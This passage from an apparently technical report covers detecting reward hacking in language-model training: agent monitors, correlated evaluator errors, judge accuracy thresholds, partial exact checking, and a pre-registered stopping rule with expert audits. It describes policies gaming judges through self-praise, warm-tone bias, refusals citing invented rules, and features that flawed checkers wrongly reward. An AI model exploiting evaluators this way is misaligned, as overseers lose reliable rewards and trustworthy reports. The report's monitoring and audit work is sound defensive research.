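The agent flagged all six runs and was within 16 steps in five of them, for about five cents per run. The monitor missed three, and showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and is suspicious only when it appears in most of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar benefit from comparing attempts by coding agents. A detector scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was given ten attempts together, against 0.45 otherwise, but it still did badly on exploits that depended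 on meaning.

The agent sometimes gave the wrong reason, as when it blamed padding and commentary in the run with the warm-tone bias, so a person should read the outputs before anyone changes the reward. It also searched finished runs, where the habit was strongest in late outputs. During training it would have less to compare, and when the researchers limited its searches, it often placed the start far too late. All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

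Exploitation began later when the favoured feature was initially rarer in good answers than in bad ones. The odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and policies took more than 450 steps to exploit it. A run can therefore show no sign of exploitation for hundreds of steps before it begins.

Wen and colleagues tried probing a model's internal activations, but the probe did little better than chance, so this method is not a ready substitute for searching the model's outputs.

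### Errors that every evaluator misses

The minimum of $d/2$ leaves out the outputs that both evaluators get wrong. If these are a share $b$ of all outputs, the average error rate is exactly $d/2 + b$.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators disagree ($d$) | 20% | 12% |
| Both are wrong ($b$) | 4% | 14% |
| Average error rate ($d/2 + b$) | 14% | 20% |

In this example, disagreement falls by 8 points while the average error rate rises by 6. Training against one evaluator can cause this when the other shares its weaknesses, as the gold judge did when it accepted invented platform rules. Adding more judges helps only a little because their errors are correlated.

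Planted errors can't fill this gap, because people can only plant the kinds of mistakes they already know about. A team that prepared wrong calculations and false quotations would not have tested its judge on a refusal that cites an invented rule. The testbed has the same limitation, since its researchers chose the biases and the features to count.

The team therefore has to check some outputs that every evaluator accepted. It should choose them at random, because any method of picking suspicious ones depends on what the team already suspects.

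### How accurate a judge must be at the start

A judge that is inaccurate before training is unlikely to be safe to use during it. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with rewards from judges of different accuracy. Each judge had the answer key, but the researchers also tested three of them without it.

| Judge | Accuracy with answer key | Accuracy without it | Effect on the policy |
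|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 55% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 62% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 74% | Improved |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | – | Improved |

The last column follows Gupta and Joshi, who report that judges at or below 81% harmed the policy and those at or above 92% helped it. Yan and colleagues are more cautious, writing that weaker judges "may even degrade" the policy. With four judges and one policy, the boundary could be anywhere between 81% and 92%, and it could fall outside that range for another task.

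The harm at 81% accuracy is surprising. The test set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so 81% accuracy corresponds to a Youden's $J$ of 0.62. If the errors were random, a policy should still learn at that level, only more slowly. Most likely, the errors followed patterns that the policy could learn to use.

The 92% figure also depends on an answer key. Without one, the best of the 12 models tested, Qwen3-235B, reached 80%. Stronger judges have appeared since, but a team without an answer key can't assume its judge is accurate enough just because the same model does well with one.

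High accuracy at the start doesn't guarantee a good result either. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give a clearer example from arithmetic problems. One of their checkers accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but policies trained with it did worse, probably because it kept pushing their answers too high or too low. Requiring around 90% accuracy on fresh outputs before starting a run is sensible, but the team still has to monitor the run after that.

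### Mixing in a trusted check

If a reliable check takes too many resources to run on every output, the team can use it for some training steps and a less demanding evaluator for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this with the flawed arithmetic checkers. Where the flaw had made progress level off too early, exact checking on one step in ten was mostly enough for the policy to keep improving, though more slowly than with exact checking throughout. Where the flaw had made training collapse, exact checking on one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required exact checking on every second step.

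In most cases, the flawed checker's false positive rate (FPR) still rose to 100%. The policy learned to produce correct working that also included the feature the checker wrongly rewarded. Once the checker accepted every answer, all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from the training steps that used this checker. All further learning came from the steps with exact checking. In such a run, a high FPR alone is not a reason to stop, and the team should instead watch the reward on the steps with exact checking.

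Exact checking requires too many verdicts for human experts to do it on most runs. These experiments lasted up to 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so checking every tenth step required up to 12,800 verdicts, and checking every second step up to 64,000. A long test suite or a much larger model could supply that many. Experts' time is better spent deciding whether training should continue.

### A stopping rule

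The team should write down its rule before training, while nobody has a promising run to defend. Meta's 65% limit on the reward model's win rate is a simple example. The table gives a fuller one, with invented thresholds for a 500-step run checked every 100 steps.

| Signal | Pause training if |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the training judge and a second judge | It is 5 points above its starting level |
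| Planted errors caught | The share is 10 points below its starting level |
| Accepted outputs that slower evaluators reject | The share exceeds 10% |
| Training reward and independent test | The reward has risen at two checks in a row and the test score has not |
| Self-internalization gap | It has moved away from zero at two checks in a row |

To choose real thresholds, the team can compare repeated samples from the starting policy and set each threshold so that chance alone would cross it about 1% of the time. With five signals and five checks, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 22% if the signals are independent. That is acceptable because an alarm leads to an audit, and only a failed audit ends the run.

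The audit needs its own budget, which nobody may spend on anything else. Suppose the team reserves 400 expert reviews, using 40 at each of the five checks and keeping 200 for alarms. Each review gets the best scrutiny available, with several experts and no time limit if necessary. For tasks that even this can't settle, the team has to audit the hardest prompts that experts can still judge. The rule could then run as follows:

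1. At every check, experts review 40 random outputs that all the evaluators accepted. The checkpoint fails if five or more are wrong.
2. If a signal crosses its threshold, training pauses. Experts review another 40 random accepted outputs, with the same limit, and also read the outputs that caused the alarm.
3. After a failure, the team returns to the last checkpoint that passed and repairs the evaluator or the reward before it resumes.
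4. If the reserve runs out, training ends and the team keeps the last checkpoint that passed.

With 40 reviews, a checkpoint fails the audit about 5% of the time if 5% of its accepted outputs are wrong, 74% of the time if 15% are, and 98% of the time if 25% are. The audit can therefore catch a serious problem but not a slight one. It also measures the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, not the FPR.

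The problem may have started before the last checkpoint that passed. In the testbed's format run, the estimated start of exploitation ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds, so a check at step 400 might well have passed. Before resuming from the last passing checkpoint, the team should search its outputs for the newly identified behavior and go back further if that behavior is already spreading. The team should also keep auditing after a long stretch without problems, since the policies that learned to praise themselves did so only after step 450.
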